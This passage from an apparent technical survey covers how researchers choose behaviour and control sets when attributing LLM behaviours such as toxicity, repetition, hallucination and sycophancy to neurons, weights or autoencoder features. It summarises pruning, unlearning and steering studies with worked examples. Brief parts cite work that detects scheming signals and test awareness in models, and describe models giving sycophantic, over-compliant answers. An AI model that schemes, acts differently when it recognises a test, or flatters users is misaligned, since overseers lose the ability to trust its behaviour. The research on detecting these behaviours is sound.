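where I is the neuron's importance on a set and ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. They tried four measures of importance: how often the activation is above zero, its average absolute size, its root mean square and its standard deviation. Average absolute size performed well most reliably.

The size of ε can change the ranking. In the example, without ε, the ratio is 15 for D and 6 for A. At ε = 0.06 both ratios are 3.75, and at ε = 0.1 A ranks higher, with 3 against 2.5 for D. Adding ε also makes the ratio depend on the scale of the control scores again, because 0.1 is large relative to scores around 0.02 but negligible relative to scores around 20.

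*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) handles small denominators in two steps. The method scores features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as many features, of which only a few are active at a time. It first replaces any control score below ε with ε and keeps the features whose ratio is above a chosen percentile. It then ranks the features it kept by behaviour score alone. If we apply this to the four components, using ε = 0.01 and keeping the top half, D and A pass, and A ranks first because its behaviour score is higher. The ratio of the component with a behaviour score of 0.01 and a control score of 0.0001 would fall from 100 to 1.

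Researchers can also use the ratio as a threshold. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) measures a weight's importance by the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over a set. It begins with a rule that deletes every weight whose importance to the forget set is more than some multiple of its general importance. With a multiple of 5, that rule would treat A, at 6, the same as D, at 15. The paper criticises this because protecting general performance then requires a high multiple, which selects too few weights for the model to forget much. Its own method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the selected weights towards zero instead of deleting them all. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a later variant that divides each ratio by the largest ratio in its layer.

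Ratios are a poor match for Wanda. The weight w is the same on both sets, so it cancels in the division:

(|w| × ‖x‖₂ on the behaviour set) / (|w| × ‖x‖₂ on the control set) = ‖x‖₂ (behaviour) / ‖x‖₂ (control).

Every weight applied to the same input therefore gets the same ratio, regardless of its size. Subtraction keeps |w| as a factor, so large weights still stand out.

### What selective pruning achieved

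Pochinkov and Schoots first tried to remove a model's ability to write computer code while keeping its ability to predict general text. They deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons (those in the MLP layers) at a time and recalculated the scores after each round. In an OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20% when accuracy on code had fallen by around 80%. When they stopped at a 5% drop on general text, accuracy on code was down by around 35%. Removing Python while keeping programming in general was harder, which suggests that those two abilities share more neurons than code and general text do.

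For toxicity, they took both sets from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 1. Comments rated 0.8 or higher formed the behaviour set, and those rated 0.2 or lower formed the control set. They had each model continue a single opening, such as "I don't care if this is controversial", 1,000 times and counted the toxic continuations. In the table, attention neurons are individual values inside the attention heads.

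| Model | Neurons removed | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 6.5% of attention | 3.5% → 0.3% | 18.0 → 18.5 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.5% of attention | 1.5% → 0.1% | 16.7 → 17.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5% of attention, 0.5% of feed-forward | 1.5% → 0.0% | 7.90 → 7.94 |

The opening was not one of the comments used to compute the scores, so the method had some effect beyond its reference set. The evidence is thin, because each model was tested on only one opening and 1.5% of 1,000 continuations is only 15. For Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots had to choose a different opening because the original led to toxic text too rarely.

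A second round of deletions in Llama-2-7B, on the same scale as the one in the table, destroyed the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 33.0% after the first round to 0%, and its perplexity rose above 100,000. No continuation exceeded the toxicity threshold, so the second round would have looked like a success if toxicity were the only measure. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect they had deleted a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations.

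Whatever the exact cause, a ratio offers little protection against such deletions because it does not show how large the control score is. B, with a ratio of 1.44, would be deleted before a component that scores 0.014 on the bad behaviour set and 0.010 on the control set, a ratio of 1.4, although B matters 90 times as much to general text. Subtraction does not solve this either, since a component with large scores can also have a large difference between them. The simplest protection is a separate rule against deleting any component whose control score is above some limit.

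### Set difference

Set difference applies such a limit through the ranking. If we take the top two components by absolute score, the behaviour list is B and A and the control list is B and C, so only A remains. Doubling the behaviour scores doesn't change this result because the ranks within each list stay the same.

The length of the lists, though, affects which components remain as well as how many the researcher removes. With the top three, the behaviour list is B, A and D, and the control list is B, C and A. Only D remains, whereas the shorter lists left A. If we use signed scores, C drops to the bottom of the control ranking, so the top two are A and B on both lists and nothing remains.

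Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used set difference to look for weights used only for mathematics. They computed Wanda scores on 500 school mathematics problems and on 500 examples from a control task, either reading comprehension or general knowledge. In each layer, they selected the top K% of weights for mathematics, excluding any that were also in the top K% for the control task. They set the selected weights to zero and tested the model on 200 mathematics problems from a separate test split. They ran the experiment five times, with different samples, on each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

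Deleting the top mathematics weights without the control list eliminated the models' mathematical ability but also destroyed their performance on the other tasks. With the control list, mathematical performance still collapsed, but performance on the other tasks fell about as much as it did when the same number of random weights were deleted. Both methods used Wanda, so the control list accounts for the difference. Christ and colleagues tried values of K from 0.01% to 15% and reported the best one for each comparison, so the result probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. The best value for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 15%, which is far too many weights for a small circuit.

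Multiplying the selected weights by a factor slightly above 1, instead of deleting them, raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 4 to 17% without reducing performance on the other tasks. This gain is useful evidence because few changes raise a score, whereas almost any damage can lower it.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) uses a similar rule to make a model forget facts relevant to biological weapons. It discards every feature active on more than a set share of the control tokens, for example 1%, and sorts the rest by how often they are active on the forget set. This limit is absolute, whereas a top-K list always contains the same number of components. But the rule counts only how often a feature is active, so a feature active on 0.9% of general text could pass even if it is essential there. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports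 that the earlier method had significant side effects on general ability. It attributes them to both the selection rule and the intervention, which held the selected features at a fixed value.

None of these formulas can separate a behaviour from general ability if both use the same components to the same degree. Mishra concludes that this is true of reasoning in the models he studied, because he could not separate components' importance for reasoning from their general importance. This seems to conflict with the result of Christ and colleagues, but they scored single weights, while he worked with whole attention heads and neurons. One neuron can contain some weights that mainly serve mathematics and others that do not.

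### Removing toxicity and repetition from OPT

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tested subtraction on the OPT model with 125 million parameters. They drew the toxic set from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Perspective API, a rating service, scored the toxicity of each of OPT's replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the 93 prompts whose replies scored at least 0.9. The prompts themselves need not be toxic.

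The second behaviour was repetition. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured it as the number of different tokens in a reply divided by the total number. A ten-token reply that alternates between "stop" and a comma has a ratio of 2/10 = 0.2. They asked ChatGPT to write prompts that might cause repetition, and selected 53 for which OPT's replies had a ratio of at most about 0.5. One was "Love is something that". OPT continued it with "is shared by all" and then repeated the full sentence. For both behaviours, the control set was 128 random passages from C4.

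After subtracting the scores, they deleted 100 neurons to reduce toxicity, about 0.3% of the total, from the first of the two linear layers in OPT's MLP blocks. To reduce repetition, they deleted about 7,000 individual weights, about 0.03% of the total, from the same layers.

With LRP scores, the replies became less toxic on average in the first experiment and less repetitive in the second, though the effect varied from prompt to prompt. Perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text, hardly changed in the best configurations. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues show these changes only in graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the percentages that Pochinkov and Schoots report. Deleting only 20 neurons also clearly reduced repetition, but they recommend deleting weights instead. Removing very few components generally changed little, while removing more hurt the model's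 other abilities.

They ran the same experiments with Wanda and with plain gradients. Both methods reduced toxicity somewhat, but less than LRP, and in some configurations they also preserved general performance. Gradients reduced repetition moderately, while Wanda reduced it very little. LRP's advantage over Wanda is plausible given the formulas. Subtracting a weight's Wanda scores on the two sets gives |w| times the difference in input size between the sets. A weight can therefore stand out because its input is larger on toxic prompts, even if it has no influence on the toxic words. LRP starts from the output, so it is less likely to pick out such weights.

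The comparison is less even for single weights than for neurons. With Wanda, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues ranked weights within each row of a weight matrix and removed the same share from every row, because Wanda had performed best this way in their circuit experiments. With LRP and gradients, they ranked all the weights together, so they could remove many from one row and none from another. If a behaviour depends on a few concentrated weights, the row-wise rule puts most of the deletions elsewhere. This may explain some of LRP's advantage in reducing repetition.

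A more serious problem is that the graphs of individual replies show the same 93 and 53 prompts used to compute the attribution scores. The paper's appendix on these experiments adds other layers and kinds of component, but describes no test on held-out prompts. The results therefore show that the deletions changed the replies to these prompts, but not whether OPT would be less toxic on others.

The way the prompts were chosen probably exaggerates the effect too. Every prompt in the toxic set was selected because its reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1. If the deletions change the reply at all, the new score can fall much further than it can rise, so average toxicity would probably drop even if the deleted neurons had no special connection to toxicity. Deleting 100 random neurons would show how large that drop is. The comparison with Wanda and gradients is slight evidence that the choice of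 neurons also matters, because each method removed 100 neurons and LRP reduced toxicity the most.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues list the reference sets as a limitation. They say reliable correction needs samples that isolate the behaviour without overlapping with general abilities, and they call for principled methods of building such sets. Pochinkov and Schoots make a similar point about selective pruning, which works only if a dataset neatly captures the ability to be removed.

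The repetition prompts illustrate the difficulty. About a third of them are one word repeated three times, such as "Okay, okay, okay", and continuing the pattern is a reasonable reply. Several others are instructions such as "Repeat this:", which ask for repetition. The components that score high on these prompts may include those that copy earlier words, which a model also needs when a name or technical term comes up again. Subtraction spares these components only if their control scores are high enough, which depends on how often the 128 web passages require copying.

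## Choosing the examples: labels and matching

OPT repeated itself after both "Repeat this:" and "Love is something that", but only the second reply is a fault. Anyone building a behaviour set must decide whether to label an example bad by the subject of the prompt or by what the model did in reply. They must also decide what the control examples should share with the bad ones, so that the behaviour is the main difference between the two sets.

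### Labelling prompts, replies and pairs of replies

Labelling examples by prompt is the easiest method, but it can mislead a researcher looking for the components that lead a model to give dangerous advice. Suppose the behaviour set is 100 dangerous questions and the control set is 100 harmless ones. If the model gives dangerous advice in reply to 30 of the dangerous questions and declines to answer the other 70, the components that make it decline are active in more of the behaviour set than the components that promote the advice. The researcher could then delete the model's safeguards by mistake. Prompt labels are better suited to studying how a model processes a prompt, for example how it detects that a question is dangerous.

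The toxicity sets of Pochinkov and Schoots have a similar limitation. People wrote the comments, so the labels show which text is toxic but not when the model would write such text.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues labelled the model's own replies, so the behaviour is certain to occur in the behaviour set if the ratings are right. Rating errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 replies are toxic, and a rater flags 90% of the toxic replies and 5% of the others. The behaviour set then has 180 toxic replies and 490 harmless ones, so only 27% of it is toxic. With a stricter threshold, the rater might flag 50% of the toxic replies and 0.5% of the others. The set would then have 100 toxic replies and 49 harmless ones, making it 67% toxic, but it would shrink from 670 examples to 149.

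Labelling replies as good or bad also leaves the two sets with different prompts. A researcher can avoid this by sampling several replies to each prompt and comparing a bad reply with a good one.

### Always wrong against always right

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled replies to look for neurons behind hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They dropped questions when the model replied that it did not know. Ten wrong answers out of ten suggest a stable tendency, whereas a single one might be an accident of random sampling.

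They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, and trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions. Unlike an attribution score, this contribution measures a neuron's activity and does not track its effect on the final answer. A penalty applied during training set most of the classifier's weights to zero, and they called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model.

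The classifier's training examples also contrasted answer words with other words. GPT-4o marked the words that stated the answer in each reply, and only those from false answers counted as bad examples. The comparison examples were the answer words from correct replies and all the other words from both kinds of reply. A neuron that responds to any factual claim, or to sentence writing in general, would therefore be of little use to the classifier.

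On new trivia questions, the classifiers identified false answers with 70 to 84% accuracy across six models. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons reached 56 to 68%. Accuracy was similar on biomedical questions, but on questions about invented things it ranged from 43% to 97%. The 43% result was worse than that of random neurons in the same model.

The random neurons did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the two groups of answers must differ in ways that show up throughout the model. One likely reason is that the two groups answer different questions. Questions a model always gets right tend to be about well-known facts, and those it always gets wrong tend to be about obscure ones. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would predict false answers well even if it had no part in producing them.

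Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. When they multiplied the neurons' activations by up to three, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information and abandon correct answers when challenged. They conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of telling the truth. The questions they dropped would allow a more direct test. If the control set consisted of obscure questions to which the model replied that it did not know the answer, both sets would contain unfamiliar subjects, but only one would contain invented answers.

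In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two models with 4 billion parameters. They also kept only questions that a model got right ten times or never, but they counted a refusal to answer as wrong. Their hallucination set could therefore include questions for which the model never invented an answer. They checked answers by matching text, so a correct answer in unexpected words would also count as wrong.

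The selected neurons still predicted the labels, but in Gemma 3 4B the selection depended heavily on the questions. The 10 neurons selected using trivia questions and the 8 selected using biomedical questions had 4 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The neurons selected using web search questions included one of the trivia neurons and none of the biomedical ones.

The classifier trained on biomedical questions did best on its own subject, with an AUROC of 0.97, and worst on others, with 0.63 on trivia and 0.65 on web questions. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A difference between right and wrong answers that exists only in the biomedical data would produce this pattern, but Cavus and colleagues did not look for one. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the share of trivia questions answered correctly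 by 2.4 percentage points. The effect is small, and it is the opposite of what we would expect, since these neurons are supposed to cause false answers.

### A good and a bad reply to the same prompt

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids differences between prompts by pairing good and bad replies to the same prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then begun to behave badly on other subjects. In a second experiment, they collected 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

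They scored the features of a sparse autoencoder on each token of the prompt:

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the reply. A feature scores high if it is more active than usual and makes the reply more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the good reply's score from the bad reply's.

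The model processes the prompt before it generates either reply, so a is the same for both replies and only the gradient can differ. Suppose the prompt is about medicine and a medical feature is 4 above its average, with g · d = −0.5 for both replies. The feature scores 2 on each, so the difference is 0. Suppose a sarcasm feature is 2 above its average, with g · d = −0.6 for the bad reply and −0.1 for the good one. Its difference is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. If the good replies came from prompts about cars, where the medical feature is at its average, the medical feature's difference would be 2 − 0 = 2 and it would rank first.

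Pairing cannot remove differences between the replies. If the researcher sums the loss over all the words and the bad reply is twice as long as the good one, the medical feature's gradient might be −1 for the bad reply and −0.5 for the good one. Its score would then rise from 0 to 2. Averaging the loss over the words would remove this effect of length, but not the effect of a consistent difference in tone. The scores also cover only the prompt, so they miss a feature that first becomes active halfway through a bad reply.

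Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the 100 highest-scoring features, many of which were linked to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". They tested each feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model writes. They compared the results with those for 100 features chosen by a second method, based on the difference in average activations between the bad model and a separate, well-behaved model. More features from the first set changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Pairing may explain only part of this difference, because the first method also used attribution while the second used activations.

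The same feature ranked first in both experiments. Steering with it raised misaligned behaviour by 53% in one and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it produces aggressive and inflammatory text. The two behaviours may have a common cause in the model, or the bad replies in both sets may just have been more heated than the good ones. Pairs in which the bad reply is calm would help distinguish these explanations.

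Pairs are only available for prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. Gao and colleagues discarded these cases. If a model gives a bad reply to each prompt 10% of the time, ten samples per prompt will include at least one good and one bad reply for about 65% of prompts. At 1%, this falls to about 10%, so rare behaviour needs many more samples.

### Does stricter selection change the circuit?

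Many researchers keep only the clearest examples of a behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) offers a way to check how much this affects the circuit. The paper studies whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next in a sentence. A typical clean prompt is "The victim was examined by the", and its corrupted version is "The victim was blinded by the". The output measure is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people, minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. A model gets a pair right if this measure is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

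Each of the four models got 45 to 50% of 9,532 pairs right. For each model, Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 500 of the pairs it got right and took the smallest circuit in their search that was at least 85% faithful. They then repeated the search using only the 3,076 pairs that all four models got right. In a separate experiment, they used each model's own pairs again but replaced the nouns in the output measure with names of people, places, organisations and products.

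| Model | Pairs it got right | Overlap after restricting to shared pairs | Overlap after changing nouns to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4,734 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4,371 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 4,300 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The stricter selection changed the circuits very little. Drawing a different random 500 pairs gave overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, so chance alone could explain most of the values in the third column. Qwen's overlap is lower mainly because its second circuit has only 8,836 connections, compared with 12,017 in the first, which limits the overlap to at most 0.74.

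However, this was a mild test, because the two searches used largely the same examples. The shared pairs make up 65 to 72% of the pairs that each model got right. In both searches, Punzo and colleagues also required the output measure to differ by more than 0.5 between the clean and the corrupted prompt, but this excluded at most about 1% of the pairs. Most importantly, neither search included pairs that the model got wrong, and Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits therefore cannot explain the model's failures. Similarly, a circuit built from a model's most toxic replies might not explain its milder insults.

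Changing the nouns to names had a larger effect, although the comparison in the last column uses circuits of equal size. This experiment also required removing the final "the" from the sentences and selecting new pairs. Still, what Punzo and colleagues chose to measure seems to have mattered more than how strictly they selected the examples.

### Why the control set has to match

Good labels are not enough if the two sets differ in other ways. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a share p of the behaviour set and a share q of the control set. A component that contributes 1 when the behaviour occurs, and 0 otherwise, will average p on the first set and q on the second:

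expected contrastive score = p − q.

If p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the component scores 0.3. If every example in the behaviour set is a forum post and no control example is, a component that responds to the format of forum posts and contributes 0.5 to each will score 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. It ranks above the component we are looking for, even though its effect is half as large and it has no connection to the behaviour. Collecting more examples does not help, because it only makes the estimates of 0.3 and 0.5 more precise.

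The format is a confounder here because it varies with the behaviour and can be mistaken for its cause. We could improve the labels until p − q is above 0.5, for example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. We could also match the sets by adding forum posts to the control set. If 40% of the control examples are forum posts, the format component scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, which ties with the behaviour component. If all of them are forum posts, the format component scores zero.

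The toxicity experiment on OPT compared short openings with random web passages, so its two sets differed in more than toxicity. A closer control would have been openings from the same collection to which OPT gave harmless replies.

Length is one of the easiest differences to overlook. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares prompts that call for reasoning with prompts that call for recalling a fact. Its first dataset came from a set of mathematics problems and a set of factual questions, and the number of tokens alone predicted the label very well. Pairing each reasoning prompt with a factual one of almost the same length removed this difference but left only 20 usable examples. A larger set of controls reduced the length difference without losing as many examples, but the prompts still differed in vocabulary and subject.

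Sometimes researchers can rewrite the controls instead of discarding them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines classifiers that seem to detect whether a model recognises a test. Test questions usually have a standard format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary users write freely, so a classifier may have learned only the format. To separate the effect of format from the effect of being a test, the paper uses test questions and ordinary requests, each in both structured and free-form versions. It creates the structured ordinary requests by rewriting users' requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

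If a component contributes 0.5 to anything in multiple-choice format, comparing multiple-choice tests with free-form requests gives it a score of 0.5, but comparing them with requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions gives it 0. The drawback is that the matched controls are no longer typical of what users ask, because some requests make no sense as multiple-choice questions and the paper rewrites only suitable ones.

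### Swapping the control set

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how much the control set matters. It looked for edges between sparse autoencoder features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B. An edge counts as present on a prompt if both features are active and their directions are similar enough. Its score is the share of behaviour prompts on which it is present minus the share of control prompts on which it is present, which is the p − q formula with an effect of 1. The score measures activity and does not estimate the effect on the output.

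They kept the 30 highest-scoring edges, averaged the feature directions in each layer, and steered the model away from those averages. For toxicity, the original behaviour set was web text with a toxicity rating above 0.85, and the control set was web text rated below 0.10. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they used multiple-choice survey questions in which the user first states an opinion.

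They then tried other control sets while keeping the behaviour set the same. Only in the last condition did both sets change, because they divided the examples at random again. In the table, edge overlap and vector similarity compare each result with the original one. A vector similarity of 1 means the steering directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The reduction is the average drop in either the probability of toxicity, according to a classifier, or the probability that the model picks the answer the user favours.

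| Behaviour | Control set | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| | New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| | Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| | New sample from the same source | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
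| | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| | Both sets redrawn | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

When general web text was the control, the toxicity circuit shared almost no edges with the original, but steering still worked. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging step, because different edges can involve features that point in roughly the same direction. It probably also helps that toxicity is visible in the words of the prompt. Nearly any ordinary text lacks those words, so features related to hostile language stand out whichever control set the researcher uses.

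For sycophancy, discovery failed when the reference set was unrelated text, and the p − q formula shows why. An edge that responds to the multiple-choice format is present on almost every survey question and on hardly any Wikipedia passage, so it scores close to 1. An edge that is present when the model gives in to the user, on perhaps 60% of the questions, scores at most 0.6. Format edges can therefore fill all 30 places. If both sets contain survey questions, format edges score about 1 − 1 = 0 and are not selected. Saadatinia and colleagues also attribute the failure to the format missing from the unrelated text.

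But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because a new sample of controls from the same source also reduced the effect on sycophancy, from 0.070 to 0.014. Saadatinia and colleagues treat effects below 0.02 as noise in their main results. When they redrew both sets, the effect returned in full. The original controls may have matched the behaviour set in some further way, such as the subjects of the questions or the kinds of people who asked them.

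Almost any harmless text apparently works as the control if the goal is only to make Gemma-2-2B less toxic. The choice matters for identifying which edges are involved, because different harmless texts give almost completely different answers. The steering result also doesn't show which circuit is right. In one example, a steered reply to an angry message about a website turned into stiff, official prose. Steering away from informal language in general might lower the toxicity score in much the same way.

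### Dangerous questions

Suppose we want to find the components that a model uses to recognise dangerous questions. Because we are studying how it reads the prompt, we can label prompts. The behaviour set contains questions such as "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?", and three invented components respond to it:

- The danger detector contributes 1 if the person asking seems to intend harm.
- The alarm detector contributes 1.5 if the question contains a word such as "kill" or "poison", as 80% of the dangerous questions do. Its average is therefore 1.2.
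- The victim detector contributes 0.8 if the question mentions a person or animal that could come to harm, as all the dangerous questions do.

The table gives their contrastive scores with four control sets.

| Control set | Example | Danger detector | Alarm detector | Victim detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | "How long should I bake a potato?" | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Computer questions with alarming words | "How do I kill a frozen program?" | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
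| Questions about safety | "What should I do if my dog has eaten rat poison?" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous questions | "How much chocolate would kill a dog?" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm detector, which responds to alarming words, ranks first when the control set consists of recipes. A researcher might conclude that it recognises danger, but it would respond in the same way to a question about weedkiller. Using harmless questions with alarming words as controls removes it from the ranking, provided that such words are as common in the control set as in the behaviour set. The victim detector remains, because a question about killing a frozen program involves no victim. If most of the control questions were about computers, they would also introduce a new difference in subject between the two sets.

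The safety questions match the dangerous ones in subject and vocabulary, and differ mainly in what the person wants to do. *ATLAS* (2026), which looks for internal signals of behaviours such as scheming, uses the same kind of control. It compares prompts about scheming with honest counterparts and keeps the topic recognisable, so that particular words or subjects are less likely to explain the result.

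Even well-matched examples can differ in a way that nobody thought of, so it helps to also test the selected components on minimal pairs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this by changing one attribute of an input at a time. A feature that represents the attribute should become more active when the attribute is added and less active when it is removed. For example, we could replace "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" with "How can I get rid of my neighbour's dog for good?" This removes the alarming word but keeps the threat, so a component that detects alarming words should stop activating, while one that detects danger should stay active.

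### When the control set contains the behaviour

The last row of the table shows overmatching, where the control set resembles the behaviour set so closely that it includes some of the behaviour. A worried owner might ask how much chocolate would kill a dog, but so might someone who wants to poison one. If the danger detector responds to half of the control questions, its score drops to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It still ranks first in this example, but a component that scored 0.6 because of some overlooked difference between the sets would now outrank it. If the detector responded to all of the control questions, it would score zero and we would miss it.

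Researchers can easily overmatch by accident. To match the subject and style of toxic forum comments, a researcher might take the control comments from the same arguments. Many of these controls will be sarcastic or contemptuous even if a rater gives them low toxicity scores. The simplest check is to read a sample. If 60 out of 200 control comments are abusive, q is about 0.3. Dividing every score by p − q would not fix the ranking, so the researcher has to remove the abusive comments or find better controls.

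A wide gap between the labels, such as toxicity ratings above 0.85 and below 0.10, keeps q low but can make the matching worse. Comments with the lowest ratings may be about gardening, while most toxic ones are about politics. Suppose that p = 0.9, that politics comes up in 80% of the behaviour set, and that a politics component contributes 2 whenever it does.

| Control set | q | Share about politics | Behaviour component | Politics component |
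|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very mild comments | 0 | 30% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Comments from the same arguments | 0.2 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The second control set contains some of the behaviour and gives the behaviour component a lower score, but it is better because that component now ranks first. Some overmatching can therefore be worth accepting if it removes a larger confounder.

Researchers can also overmatch by making the sets equal on something that is part of the behaviour. If toxic and polite replies contain the same number of insults, the components that produce insults will cancel, and only those behind other forms of toxicity will remain. A less obvious case is the hallucination experiment, which uses obscure questions in both sets. This helps find what leads a model to produce an invented answer instead of "I don't know". But if the aim is to learn how the model detects that a subject is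 unfamiliar, which may be the first step towards a false answer, the same matching would hide the relevant components.

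## Reference sets that mix several mechanisms

A behaviour set can have accurate labels and a well-matched control set and still contain examples produced by different mechanisms. A toxic reply may be an insult or a threat, and the model may use different components to produce each. Researchers who average attribution scores over all the toxic replies assume that the model processes them in the same way. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure doesn't check this assumption and returns a single circuit even if the assumption is false.

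Suppose a behaviour set contains insults and threats, and that four components have these invented scores:

| Component | Insults | Threats | Average, half insults | Average, 80% insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |

P contributes only to insults and Q only to threats, while R contributes equally to both. S makes the wording more heated, which helps produce insults but hinders calm, menacing threats.

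If half the replies are insults, P, Q and R have the highest averages. They look like a single circuit for toxicity, although no reply uses both P and Q. Faithfulness might not reveal the mixture either, because without S, these three components would reproduce the model's full output on both kinds of reply, giving the circuit a faithfulness of 1 on each.

If 80% of the replies are insults, Q falls to last place. A researcher who deletes the top two components will delete P and S. This leaves the main source of threats intact and removes the component that suppressed them, so the model may threaten people more.

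Opposite signs can also cancel. S averages 0 in the even mixture, although it is the second-strongest component for both kinds of reply. Averaging absolute scores would rank S first, at 0.8, but would not show that it opposes threats.

### One circuit for two tasks

To find out whether real circuits merge in this way, Rai and colleagues mixed unrelated tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model has to remember what goes with what, as in "The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 addition prompts, then 600 entity-binding prompts, then 300 of each. Each time they kept the top 5% of edges and tested the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from each task.

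| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits is almost useless on the other's task. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Anyone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

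The mixed circuit is largely a combination of parts from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in every combination of tasks, models and methods they tried, with 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges appearing in at least one single-task circuit.

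They also varied the proportions in steps of 10%. In Llama, the mixed circuits explained both tasks about as well as dedicated circuits at nearly every proportion. In GPT-2 small, they mixed sentences like the Mary and John one with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. A circuit found on sequence completion alone had a faithfulness of −0.47 on the Mary and John sentences. When those sentences made up 30% of the set, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a dedicated one, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit.

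A minority mechanism can therefore remain in the circuit after averaging, but this probably depends on the circuit's size. A circuit with 5% of the edges contains about 50,000 in Llama, which has roughly a million, and about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. The toxicity experiment on OPT selected only 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total. A selection that small could easily omit a mechanism behind a small share of the toxic replies.

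Merging also depends on the attribution method. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on the even mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly lost entity binding. They therefore say that merging can happen and does not show up in the faithfulness score, but not that it happens in every mixture. Merging can also happen without gradients. When they ablated every edge directly in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit again worked on both tasks, with a faithfulness of 0.84 on the Mary and John sentences and 0.46 on sequence completion.

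### Variants of a single task

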